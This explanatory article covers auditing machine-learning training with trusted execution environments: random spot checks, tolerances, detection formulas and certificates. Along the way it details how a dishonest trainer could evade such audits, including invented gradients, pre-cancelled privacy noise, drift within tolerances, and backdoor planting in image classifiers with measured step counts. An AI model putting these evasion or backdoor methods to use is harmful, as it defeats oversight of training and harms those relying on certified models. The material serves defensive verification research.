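# Auditing AI training steps with trusted hardware: tolerances, deviation budgets and random spot checks

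## What is being checked, and by whom?

Auditing training steps with trusted hardware checks whether a company trained a machine-learning model as it declared. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast, but their owner can make them return any result. The audit adds a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of an ordinary processor. The machine's owner cannot access this area, and outsiders can identify the program running in it. A TEE is too slow to train a large model by itself, but it can repeat a few training steps, picked at random and in secret, and compare its results with those the GPU submitted.

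Several groups have built systems on this plan. *GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) is designed to keep hidden malicious behaviour out of models that clients train in the cloud. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AFTUNE, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) audit a kind of training that protects the privacy of the people whose records are in the data. In all such audits, a GPU and a TEE that run the same computation correctly still get slightly different numbers, so the check must accept small differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide tampering within them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* treats this problem most fully.

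### One step of training

A neural network computes its output from an input and from a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps; the language-model runs of Ge and colleagues take between 5,630 and 15,330. At each step the machine draws a batch of examples from the training data, 32 to 256 of them in these runs. It passes each example through the network and measures the error with a loss function. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The machine averages the gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

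$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ the averaged gradient and $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameters, and the formula shows the simplest one. AdamW, which Ge and colleagues use for their language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so a false gradient at one step still has some effect on later steps.

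Anyone who holds the parameters, the optimizer's state, the batch and the random seeds can compute a step again. The audit depends on this.

Trainers often limit the length of a gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They choose a maximum length, the clipping norm $C$, and scale any longer gradient down to it. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.6 is unchanged. Trainers usually do this for stability, because an occasional very large gradient can ruin a run.

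Clipping also helps an audit catch sabotage, because it limits how far one false step can move the parameters. If nothing limits the gradient's length, a trainer who wants the run to end at the parameters $\theta^*$ of a sabotaged model can submit $(\theta_t - \theta^*)/\eta_t$ as the gradient at the last step, and the update lands exactly on $\theta^*$. Random checks would usually miss a single false step among thousands. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues clip every gradient for this reason. Once the gradient's length cannot exceed $C$, the simple update above moves the parameters by at most $\eta_t C$, so the trainer has to falsify many steps, any of which might be checked.

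### Training with privacy noise

The procedure that Ge and colleagues set out to verify is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it its present form. It limits what a finished model reveals about any one record in the training data. Differential privacy, the standard behind it, concerns two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A training procedure $M$ meets the standard if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

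$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Ge and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 2$ in most of their experiments. At that value, including the record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as probable as it would be without the record, apart from the allowance $\delta$, which they set at one in 100,000 or less.

DP-SGD changes the ordinary step in two places. It clips the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately, before averaging, so that no record can contribute more than $C$ to the sum. (Where privacy is not the aim, Abadi and colleagues remark, it usually suffices to clip the average.) It then adds random noise $z$:

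$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

$B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Each entry of the noise $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma C$. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the noise grows with $C$ because it has to mask the contribution of each clipped example.

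The aggregate gradient is the average of the clipped gradients before noise is added. In Ge and colleagues' finished system, the GPU submits this vector at every step and the TEE checks it. An honestly computed aggregate gradient is never longer than $C$, because it is an average of vectors that are each no longer than $C$.

### What the TEE provides

The usual definition of a TEE comes from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a TEE as an environment with some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside it, or alter the code. Outsiders here include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine. Intel and AMD both sell server processors with this feature. Ge and colleagues used an AMD machine and gave the protected part 64 virtual processors and 512 gigabytes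 of memory.

A remote client also needs to know which program is running inside the TEE, and it can check this through attestation. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the procedure. The processor produces a report containing a hash of the running code (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does) and details of the hardware and its firmware. It signs the report with a key held in the hardware, and the manufacturer has signed that key. The client verifies the signatures back to the manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

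If the hardware is secure, the client now knows which program ran, though attackers have sometimes broken such hardware. The client still doesn't know whether the program's inputs were correct. A correct program given a false gradient will still produce a valid signature, even though the resulting model is bad.

### The parties and their motives

The trainer is the party that controls the GPU and may cheat. The other party wants assurance but cannot watch the run. In GINN and AFTUNE, this is a client who has paid a cloud provider. In Ge and colleagues' scheme, a company is the trainer, individuals supply their records, and a regulator demands evidence on those individuals' behalf. An inspector has a similar role in proposals for arms-control-style agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that an outside verifier re-run short segments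 of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, rather than in a TEE beside the GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such replays as still needing research and development.

The client or regulator often cannot repeat training steps on their own machines because the trainer cannot hand over the materials. AFTUNE's clients may not see the parameters of a proprietary model, and a regulator who collected everyone's medical records to check a privacy promise would create a new privacy problem. So the TEE sits on the trainer's premises, processes the confidential material there, and releases only a verdict with an attestation.

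The most obvious motive for cheating is money. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained with one pass over 50,000. Such a model may pass rough tests but do worse on unusual inputs. A provider can also start from a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or switch to one partway through.

Other trainers may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues describe the common method for images, in which the attacker stamps a pattern on some training pictures and changes their labels, for instance from "dog" to "cat". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, so testing its accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker may be a single employee or an intruder who has taken over the provider's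 machines.

Even a company that doesn't want to save money or harm anyone has a motive to leave out privacy noise, because the noise makes models worse. Ge and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Without privacy, it labelled 92.4 percent of the test pictures correctly. With DP-SGD, its accuracy was 72.2 percent at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 53.5 percent at $\varepsilon = 2$. A company that secretly left out the noise could publish the better model and advertise the stronger protection. As a sign that declared and actual privacy can differ in practice, Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Chourasia and colleagues, who reported that one component of Apple's differential privacy framework ran with the protection disabled. That case involved collecting data from users, not training a model, and a wrong setting does not prove intent.

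### Two simple designs that fail

Running all of the training inside the TEE would let attestation cover every step and leave the trainer nothing to falsify, but it is much slower than training on a GPU. On the language tasks of Ge and colleagues, it takes an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on a single GPU, and on CIFAR-10 about 20 times as long. For RoBERTa-large, a language model that they fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, one pass over the data takes 29 minutes on the GPU and would take about four hours and twenty minutes in the TEE; the full schedule has ten passes. They estimated the TEE times by timing five steps and extrapolating for the language tasks, and from the measured time to recompute one batch for CIFAR-10. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues had found a wider gap on older hardware, where one image network processed about 60 images per second on a GPU and 1.5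 in the TEE. Some new GPUs contain their own TEE, including the NVIDIA chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but the older ones that fill many data centres do not.

A second design splits the work between the GPU and the TEE. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes, which take the most computation, and sends the gradients to the TEE. The TEE clips them, adds the noise, updates the parameters and sends the new state back. This is fast, and it looks safe because the steps that protect privacy all happen inside the TEE.

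The TEE does not verify where the gradients came from. Ge and colleagues describe how a trainer could exploit this by keeping a second model outside the TEE and training it without any privacy protection. At each step, the GPU then returns invented gradients that pull the TEE's model towards the second one. Clipping does not stop this, because 256 invented gradients of length $C$, all pointing the same way, pass through unchanged and average to a vector of length $C$. The TEE then adds the required noise to a vector that the rules do not allow. Gradients from honest examples partly cancel, and the longest honest average that the researchers measured was $0.38C$ on the RoBERTa tasks and $0.65C$ on those with GPT-2, another language model.

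The privacy proof for DP-SGD also fails if the trainer invents the aggregate gradient. The proof assumes that adding or removing one record shifts the aggregate by at most $C/B$. An invented aggregate can depend on a single record as strongly as the trainer likes, within the overall limit $C$, and noise calibrated to $C/B$ does not hide that dependence.

### Recomputing some steps and accepting small differences

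The audits keep the split design, with the GPU doing the heavy work at every step, and add spot checks of a few steps that the trainer cannot predict. In a spot check, the TEE recomputes the gradient from the same parameters and batch, and its result is the trusted reference. The audit rate $p$ is the probability that any given step is checked; Ge and colleagues mostly use $p = 0.1$. Because the GPU and the TEE round their sums differently, the check accepts any submission within a set tolerance of the reference instead of requiring identical numbers.

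Each of these concessions gives a dishonest trainer a way to cheat. At $p = 0.1$, the TEE recomputes only one step in ten on average, and whatever the GPU submits on the other steps goes into the model unchecked. On the steps the TEE does recompute, a false gradient still passes if it is close enough to the true one.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a clipping norm $C$ of 1, and the trusted reference for one step is (0.3, 0.4). The normalized deviation of a submitted step is the length of its difference from the reference, divided by $C$. In their CIFAR-10 runs, Ge and colleagues reject a checked step outright if its normalized deviation exceeds 0.00146.

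| GPU's submission | Difference from the reference | Normalized deviation | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3006, 0.4008) | (0.0006, 0.0008) | 0.001 | accepted |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | rejected |

The submission (0.6, 0.8) is a full deviation, meaning one that a check would reject. The term still applies if nobody checks the step and the submission is accepted. Its length is exactly 1, so it would pass a test of length alone, and only recomputation would expose it. The submission (0.3006, 0.4008) may come from an honest trainer whose GPU rounded differently. If the trainer shifted it on purpose, it is a tolerated deviation, but the check cannot distinguish the two cases.

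Checking more steps helps only against full deviations. If the TEE recomputed every step, it would reject every full deviation, but a trainer who stayed within the tolerance could still push the model a little at each step. If each step deviates by 0.001 in the same direction, 500 steps add up to 0.5, as much as the full deviation in the table, and a CIFAR-10 run has 5,000 steps. When an audit judges each step separately, only the length of the run limits this sum.

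## How does one audited training step work?

In Ge and colleagues' protocol, the GPU sends the TEE one vector per training step, the aggregate gradient. Their security analysis covers what a trainer can do by falsifying that vector. The TEE controls the model, the optimizer and the noise. The order of the messages matters as much as their content, because a trainer who learned certain facts too early could cheat without being caught.

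### What each side holds

Before training starts, the TEE sets the initial parameters and the optimizer's state, and it chooses two random seeds. A seed is a short number that a program uses to generate a long sequence of random-looking values, and the same program with the same seed always gives the same sequence. One seed determines which examples belong to each batch, and the other determines the privacy noise. The TEE sends the GPU the parameters, the optimizer's state and the batch seed, but not the noise seed. The TEE and the GPU both have access to the training data and to a public specification of the model, the loss function and the update rule.

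The trainer can therefore work out every batch in advance but cannot choose any of them. A trainer who could choose the batches might use some records more often than the privacy calculation allows, even while computing every gradient correctly.

In GINN, by Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, the TEE supplies the seeds at each step instead. These include seeds for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, because the TEE needs to know which parts were off to repeat a step. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem in their attack experiments on language models by setting dropout to zero.

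### The sequence of one step

1. The GPU works out the batch from the batch seed and the step number. It computes a gradient for each example, clips each one to length $C$ and averages them. It then sends the TEE the step number, the batch indices (the positions of the examples in the dataset) and the aggregate gradient.
2. The TEE compares the indices with its own list and measures the length of the aggregate gradient. It ends the run if the indices are wrong or the length exceeds $C(1 + 10^{-4})$.
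3. The TEE draws a secret random "coin", which selects the step for a spot check with probability $p$.
4. If the coin selects the step, the TEE recomputes the aggregate gradient from its own copy of the parameters and compares the two. Too large a discrepancy ends the run.
5. The TEE derives a seed for this step's noise from its master noise seed and the step number, and sends it to the GPU.
6. The TEE and the GPU each generate the same noise, add it to the aggregate gradient and apply the same optimizer update.

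The index comparison confirms only that the GPU reported the right examples. The TEE has to recompute the gradient to check that it came from those examples.

In the last step, the TEE uses the GPU's vector even if it has just computed its own. This keeps the two copies of the model the same without further exchange, but tolerated deviations then enter the model on both checked and unchecked steps.

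The GPU and the TEE exchange much less data than in the simple split design, where the TEE does the clipping. In that design, with a batch of 256, the GPU sends 256 vectors per step instead of one, and the TEE returns the whole updated model instead of a short seed. The drawback of exchanging less data is that the untrusted GPU now does the clipping.

The trainer can alter the GPU's copy of the model but gains little by doing so, because the TEE releases its own copy at the end, and gradients computed from altered parameters will not match the trusted reference.

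### Why the gradient comes before the coin

If the TEE flipped the coin before the trainer submitted its gradient, and the trainer learned the result, the trainer could submit the true gradient on the steps selected for audit and a false one on all the others. At $p = 0.1$, it could falsify nine steps in ten without the audit ever catching it. Raising $p$ would leave fewer steps to falsify, but the audit would still miss every falsified step.

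In Ge and colleagues' method, the TEE draws the coin from its own source of randomness after the submission has arrived. An earlier draw could leak, because the TEE shares a machine with the trainer, who might notice it preparing for a check. Their guarantees hold even if the trainer adapts each submission to everything that has happened in the run so far, as long as the submission is final before the TEE draws that step's coin.

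Cryptographers call such a step a commitment. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) uses commitments to let parties who distrust one another toss a fair coin. Each party picks a random number and publishes a coded version that hides the number and prevents the party from changing it later. Once everyone has published, they reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the toss. The result is fair if at least one party is honest. The protocol of Ge and colleagues can be simpler because both sides trust the TEE. The GPU sends the vector itself instead of a coded version, the trainer cannot change it once it is in the TEE's memory, and the TEE tosses the coin alone.

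The trainer may still learn about past coin flips, for instance by noticing that the TEE was busier after one submission than after another. This does not help it predict the next flip, because each is independent. If the number of checks were fixed, a dishonest trainer that could count them would know that the rest of the run would go unchecked after the last one. Ge and colleagues did fix the number in their timing experiments, so that every run had the same checking workload, but this was harmless because the trainer was honest.

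### Why the gradient comes before the noise

The TEE generates the noise because a trainer could otherwise choose noise that benefits itself. Biswas and Cormode describe this danger for published statistics. An organisation that counts votes and adds privacy noise to the totals can shift the result towards its preferred candidate and blame the difference on chance. Nobody can prove otherwise, because the noise has to stay secret.

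Even if the TEE generates the noise, a trainer that sees it before submitting the gradient can subtract it in advance. For example, a model with two parameters and $C = 1$ might have a true aggregate gradient of (0.3, 0.4) and noise of (0.2, −0.1), already divided by the batch size. An honest step updates the model with the sum, (0.5, 0.3). A trainer that knows the noise can submit (0.1, 0.5) instead. The TEE then adds the noise and gets (0.3, 0.4), the true gradient without any privacy protection. The false submission has a length of about 0.51, so it passes the length check.

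In a large model, the length check would limit this trick but not prevent it. In the RoBERTa runs of Ge and colleagues, each entry of the noise has a standard deviation of about $0.0025C$. With a million trainable parameters, the noise vector is about $2.5C$ long, too long to cancel with a submission of length $C$. But the trainer could cancel the noise in the 100,000 entries that matter most to it with a vector of length about $0.8C$.

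A spot check would expose such a submission, since it is far from the trusted reference. The order of the messages protects unchecked steps, because the trainer has to choose its false gradient before it can know what noise the TEE will add. The TEE also releases a separate seed for each step, because a trainer with the master seed could compute the noise for the rest of the run.

Releasing the seed afterwards reveals little, because a trainer using the simple update rule could also work out the noise by subtraction if the TEE sent back the updated parameters instead. The trainer may try to undo one step's noise with a false gradient at a later step, but it runs the usual risk that the TEE will check that step.

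### What the length check limits

Since an honest aggregate gradient is never longer than $C$, the TEE can reject a longer submission without recomputing anything. The extra $10^{-4}$ in the limit allows for rounding when the TEE computes the length. This check needs only one pass over the vector, so the TEE makes it at every step. GINN's TEE instead clips long gradients reported by the GPU and continues training.

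The check also limits how far any false submission can be from the truth. Write $g^{\text{GPU}}$ for the submission and $g^{\text{ref}}$ for the trusted reference. By the triangle inequality, the difference between two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together:

$$\lVert g^{\text{GPU}} - g^{\text{ref}} \rVert \le \lVert g^{\text{GPU}} \rVert + \lVert g^{\text{ref}} \rVert \le C(1 + 10^{-4}) + C = (2 + 10^{-4})\,C$$

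Apart from the small allowance, both vectors lie in a ball of radius $C$, so they can be at most $2C$ apart. They are that far apart only if the honest gradient has length $C$ and the false one has the same length and points exactly the opposite way. If the honest gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and $C = 1$, the worst false one is (−0.6, −0.8), which is 1.5 away. In the language-model runs, honest averages were shorter than $C$, and the longest of them put the practical limit at about $1.38C$ for RoBERTa and $1.65C$ for GPT-2.

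This limit also applies to unchecked steps, but it bounds only the gradient, not its effect on the finished model. Ge and colleagues compare their setting with a theoretical result on learning from gradients with bounded errors, where the damage to the model is also bounded. That result assumes a convex loss function, roughly one with a single valley. Neural networks don't have one, so Ge and colleagues offer the comparison only as an analogy.

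The length check also cannot confirm that the GPU clipped each example. Suppose one example in a batch of 256 has a gradient of length $50C$. After clipping, it contributes at most $C/256$, or about $0.004C$, to the average. Without clipping, it contributes about $0.2C$. The average may still be shorter than $C$ and pass, although a single record now has 50 times the influence that the privacy proof allows. Again, the TEE has to recompute the step to detect this.

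### Letting training run ahead of the checks

A spot check takes the TEE much longer than the rest of its work on a step. If the GPU had to wait for the result each time, the audit would lose much of its speed advantage. Ge and colleagues therefore defer the checks, which they call hungry updating. When the coin selects a step, the TEE saves what it needs to repeat that step, adds a job to a queue, and then updates the model and releases the noise seed without waiting for the check. Other processes in the TEE work through the queue while training continues. If too many jobs are unfinished, the TEE pauses training.

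With this scheme, a false gradient can enter the model and influence many later steps before the TEE detects it. The model is therefore provisional until the TEE finishes the jobs still in the queue when training ends. A single failure at any point invalidates the whole run. The TEE can't repair the model by removing the bad step, because every later gradient depended on it.

GINN already used such a queue. Its TEE stores snapshots of the training state outside its protected memory, where the machine's owner could tamper with them. So the TEE attaches an authentication code to each snapshot, using a key that depends on the step number, and verifies the code before it repeats the step.

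A trainer that fails an audit loses the certificate but keeps the model, because it has a copy on the GPU. It could then start again and hope to pass by luck, so Ge and colleagues propose that the TEE permanently record the failure and that nobody certify later runs from the same TEE instance. This works only on machines with storage that the owner can't roll back to an earlier state.

### What the certificate states

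Once every queued check has passed, the TEE releases the final model with a certificate. According to Ge and colleagues, it indicates that "all audited iterations were consistent with the declared training protocol" and that the ledgers stayed within their limits. (The ledgers are running totals that the TEE keeps of the discrepancies on checked steps.)

This is a narrower statement than "the company trained the model as declared". It concerns the audited steps, and "consistent" means the discrepancies were acceptably small. On all other steps, the TEE has verified only the batch indices and the length. The certificate is strong evidence against frequent cheating, because any full deviation might be checked, but it doesn't prove that the company was honest at every step or that the finished model has the declared $\varepsilon$.

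A certificate must also identify the model it belongs to, or a company could attach it to a different one. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, an earlier version of GINN, give an exact format. The TEE signs

$$\text{SHA256}\big(\text{SHA256}(W)\,\Vert\,v\,\Vert\,\text{SHA256}(D)\,\Vert\,k\big)$$

where $W$ denotes the final parameters, $v$ the model's version number, $D$ the training dataset and $k$ the client's public key. The symbol $\Vert$ means that the items follow one another, and SHA256 is a standard function for computing hashes. If anyone changes a single parameter or record, the hash no longer matches. The message does not contain the clipping norm, the noise multiplier or the audit rate. A privacy regulator would need these as well, either in the signed message or as fixed settings in the attested program.

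### A verifier that recomputes nothing

*VERITRAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) also puts a verifier in a TEE on the cloud provider's machine, but this verifier never repeats a training step. It is meant to catch a lazy trainer, who does part of the work and makes up the rest. Once training has finished, the trainer sends the verifier the model's parameters from the end of every epoch (one pass over the training data). The verifier computes how much each parameter changed between epochs and checks whether the changes look like those of real training.

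It uses two statistical tests, and failing either one leads to rejection. The first relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Zhang and colleagues train the autoencoder on changes from genuine runs, so it reconstructs similar changes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the trainer copied the parameters from another task or filled them with random noise.

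The second test targets a cleverer forgery, in which the trainer runs only 10 of the 100 epochs and extends each parameter's path with a smooth curve. Real training is more erratic than such a curve. For each parameter, the verifier runs a standard test of whether the series of changes is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. It then compares the results across all parameters with those from its own reference runs. In one experiment on a small image classifier, the average distance from the reference runs was below 0.08 for honest training and at least 0.25 for the forgeries.

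Zhang and colleagues also tested their system against an attacker who knew the autoencoder. The attacker could craft changes with lower reconstruction errors than honest ones, but the second test still caught these changes. They did not try an attack designed to beat both tests at once, and they argue that a lazy trainer would have little reason to make the effort.

That argument applies only to trainers who want to save work. A company that ran every epoch but left out the privacy noise would still produce changes typical of real training. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues exclude backdoors from their system's scope because planting one takes extra effort, which a lazy trainer wants to avoid. To detect a wrong gradient in an otherwise normal run, a verifier needs the correct gradient for comparison. In Ge and colleagues' protocol, the TEE gets it by recomputing the step.

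## How many random checks catch a cheating trainer?

At an audit rate of 0.1, a trainer who submits a single full deviation will probably go undetected, but each further one raises the chance of getting caught.

### The detection formula

Suppose the trainer submits $M$ full deviations during a run. The TEE tosses a separate coin for each step, and with probability $1-p$ the coin leaves that step unchecked. The tosses are independent, so all $M$ false steps escape with probability $(1-p)^M$. In every other case at least one check fails, which invalidates the run:

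$$P_{\text{det}} = 1 - (1-p)^M$$

| Audit rate $p$ | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 50 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 80.3% | 99.97% |

Ge and colleagues focus on attacks with 50 false steps because, in their experiments, trainers gained little from using 50 or fewer to steer a private model towards a better one. Fifty steps are less than 1 percent of each language-model run and exactly 1 percent of a CIFAR-10 run. They timed their language-model audits at checking rates of 0.1 and 0.15, at which such an attack almost always fails. They timed CIFAR-10 audits at 0.02 and 0.05 because checks on that task add about 20 times as much overhead. At 0.02, a trainer with 50 false steps escapes detection more than one time in three.

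The length of the run does not appear in the formula. At $p = 0.1$, an audit catches 50 false steps as easily in a run of 500,000 steps as in one of 5,000. But the TEE then has to make about 50,000 checks instead of 500. (The formula changes slightly for audits that draw a fixed number of checks without repeats.)

The table gives the chance of catching a trainer who cheats. The chance that a certified run is honest also depends on how many trainers cheat. Suppose half of all trainers falsify one step each and the rest are honest. At $p = 0.1$, 90 percent of the cheaters pass, so about 47 percent of certified runs contain a false step. If the cheaters falsify 50 steps each, that share falls to about 0.5 percent.

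Both calculations assume that each trainer gets one attempt. A trainer that could restart after every failure would eventually pass. At $p = 0.1$, it would need about three attempts on average with ten false steps and about 194 with 50. Ge and colleagues' permanent record of failed audits therefore matters most against trainers that falsify only a few steps.

### A trainer who adapts

This derivation assumes that the trainer picked the false steps before the run. Ge and colleagues show that the same formula holds if the trainer picks them during the run, based on what has happened so far.

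The TEE tosses the coin for each step only after the trainer's submission has arrived, and the result does not depend on earlier tosses. Each full deviation therefore escapes with probability $1-p$, whatever the trainer knew when it chose the step and the false gradient. The probability that the first $M$ full deviations all escape is still $(1-p)^M$.

The argument also requires that the submission already counts as a full deviation before the toss. It does, because the verdict the TEE's recomputation would give does not depend on whether the TEE runs it.

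If the trainer plans 50 false steps but stops after 12, the formula applies with $M = 12$. But no strategy lets it make 50 full deviations at $p = 0.1$ and pass in more than about one in 194 runs.

### Choosing the audit rate

An auditor usually starts from the assurance it wants. If $a$ denotes the required probability of detection, solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - (1-a)^{1/M} \approx \frac{1}{M}\ln\frac{1}{1-a}$$

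The approximation is good when $p$ is small. It gives a required audit rate of about $4.6/M$ for 99 percent assurance and $6.9/M$ for 99.9 percent. With 500 false steps, a rate of about 0.01 is enough for 99 percent assurance. For the same assurance, the exact formula gives 0.088 with 50 false steps and 0.37 with ten.

If a trainer falsifies only one step, the chance of catching it equals the fraction of steps checked. To catch it with 99 percent probability, the TEE would have to recompute 99 percent of the run, which takes almost as much computation as training the model. Random checks are therefore useful only if a successful attack requires many false steps.

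Without gradient clipping, one huge gradient at the last step can replace the model, and random checks at $p = 0.1$ miss it nine times out of ten. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues rely on tight clipping to prevent this.

Since a clipped step of the simple update rule moves the parameters by at most $\eta\, C$, a trainer who wants to move them a distance $D$ by false steps alone needs

$$M \ge \frac{D}{\eta\, C}$$

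Halving the clipping norm doubles this minimum. The auditor cannot use the inequality to predict $M$, though, because nobody knows the shortest distance from a clean model to one with a working backdoor. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues looked for the answer by experiment.

### GINN's theorem

Theorem 1 in the GINN paper gives the audit rate for a trainer who falsifies a certain fraction of the steps. Let $T$ be the total number of steps, $q$ the probability that any given step is false and $a$ the required probability of catching at least one. The audit rate must then satisfy

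$$p > \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\ln(1-a)}{\ln(1-q)} - 1\right)$$

To prove this, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues count checks instead of false steps. The TEE makes about $pT$ checks, and each one lands on an honest step with probability $1-q$. All of them miss with probability $(1-q)^{pT}$, which must be no larger than $1-a$. Taking logarithms gives the theorem. The $-1$ comes from rounding the number of checks up to a whole number and has little effect in a long training run.

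When $p$ and $q$ are small, the theorem and the detection formula both give a trainer who falsifies about $M = qT$ steps a probability of escape near $e^{-pM}$. The theorem makes it easier to see that if the trainer falsifies a fixed fraction of the steps, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. For a 0.9999 probability of catching a trainer who falsifies 0.5 percent of the steps, the TEE needs about 1,840 checks. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues estimate that for a large image dataset such as ImageNet, these checks cover about 1 percent of the steps.

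Stating the attack as a fraction can also mislead. In GOAT, the 2020 version of the system, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues say that an audit rate of about 0.1 gives a probability above 0.999 of catching a trainer who falsifies five steps in every 100,000. That is true of a run with about 1.4 million steps, which would contain about 70 false ones. A run of 100,000 steps would contain only five, and the audit would catch the trainer 41 percent of the time. The 2022 paper instead uses the example of 70 false steps in a million, and its figures are consistent.

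### How many steps does a backdoor need?

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tried to plant backdoors under tight clipping in image classifiers for three small datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. The simulated attacker trains honestly for a while, then puts pictures with a trigger and a false label into the batches. Once the backdoor works well enough, the attacker goes back to honest training and resumes the attack if the backdoor fades.

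The researchers trained more than 600 models, varying the trigger, the starting time and the share of altered pictures in each batch. They kept the 267 in which the attack clearly succeeded, meaning the model did well on clean pictures and the backdoor worked on at least 85 percent of pictures with the trigger.

| Dataset | Clipping value | Learning rate | Accuracy on clean pictures | Successful attacks |
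|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | at least 95% | 124 |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | at least 95% | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | at least 90% | 94 |

For these models, they calculated the audit rate at which the attack would escape at most once in a thousand runs. The audit-rate axes on their plots go up to about 0.04 for MNIST, 0.06 for GTSRB and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. A rate of 0.2 meets that limit for an attack with about 31 false steps, so the quickest attacks on CIFAR-10 seem to have needed no more than a few dozen.

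A big patch in several colours was the most effective trigger, perhaps because its effect on the model lasted longer after the attack stopped. Photo filters that changed the tone of the whole picture needed many more steps, because the model had to give different labels to two pictures that looked nearly the same.

An attack's success also depended on when it began. Attacks that began very early wasted steps on a model that had not yet learned the task, and honest training then tended to undo the damage. Attacks late in the run did not get far because the learning rate was too small. Attacks worked best when they began between these extremes, except on MNIST, where the model learned so quickly that an early start worked well. Attacks that spread the false steps at random over the run failed.

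On MNIST and GTSRB, the very small learning rates probably slowed the attacker at least as much as the clip did. The researchers used the Adam optimizer for both datasets. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor leaves its updates almost unchanged.

### The ImageNet attacks

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues also attacked ResNet34, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layers, which hold 10 million of its 21 million parameters, for 30 passes over the data. The attack began at the start of the third pass, with altered pictures in half of each batch. The trigger had to make the model classify pictures from 10 or 50 of the 1,000 categories as a single target category.

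| Categories attacked | Clipping value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Backdoor success | False steps | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 280 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 2,540 | 0.0027 |
| 50 | 5 or 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 181 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1,380 | 0.005 |

The last column again allows the attack to escape once in a thousand runs. By the detection formula, each false step escapes with probability 0.976 at an audit rate of 0.024, so all 280 escape with probability $0.976^{280}$, or about 0.0011.

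These rates are low. According to Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, the auditor would need a rate above 0.1 only if an attack could succeed in fewer than about 70 steps, which they consider unlikely under strict clipping. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because they measured the number of steps for only one kind of attack, which computes real gradients from altered pictures. An attacker who controls the GPU can instead train a sabotaged model separately, then submit whichever vector within the clipping limit moves the audited model toward it fastest. This attack can't need more steps than the one they tested, and it may need far fewer.

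The looser clips seem to have done little, since tightening the clip from 5 to 2 did not change the number of false steps in the table. The paper describes clipping as forcing gradients into a narrow interval, which fits a limit on each entry better than a limit on the length of the whole vector. If the TEE clipped each entry, a clip of 5 at the learning rate of 0.05 lets one false gradient move every parameter by up to 0.25. That is far larger than a typical parameter in such a network, so a single false step might still be decisive.

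Tightening the clip from 2 to 0.0005, a factor of 4,000, made the same attack take nine times as many steps for 10 categories. It also reduced the model's accuracy.

### What tight clipping did to honest training

Tight clipping barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained 30 honest ResNet56 models, some with clips of 0.001 or 0.0005 and some with no clip. At a learning rate of 0.1, the clipped models were only slightly less accurate than the unclipped ones. The learning rate affected accuracy much more than the clip did.

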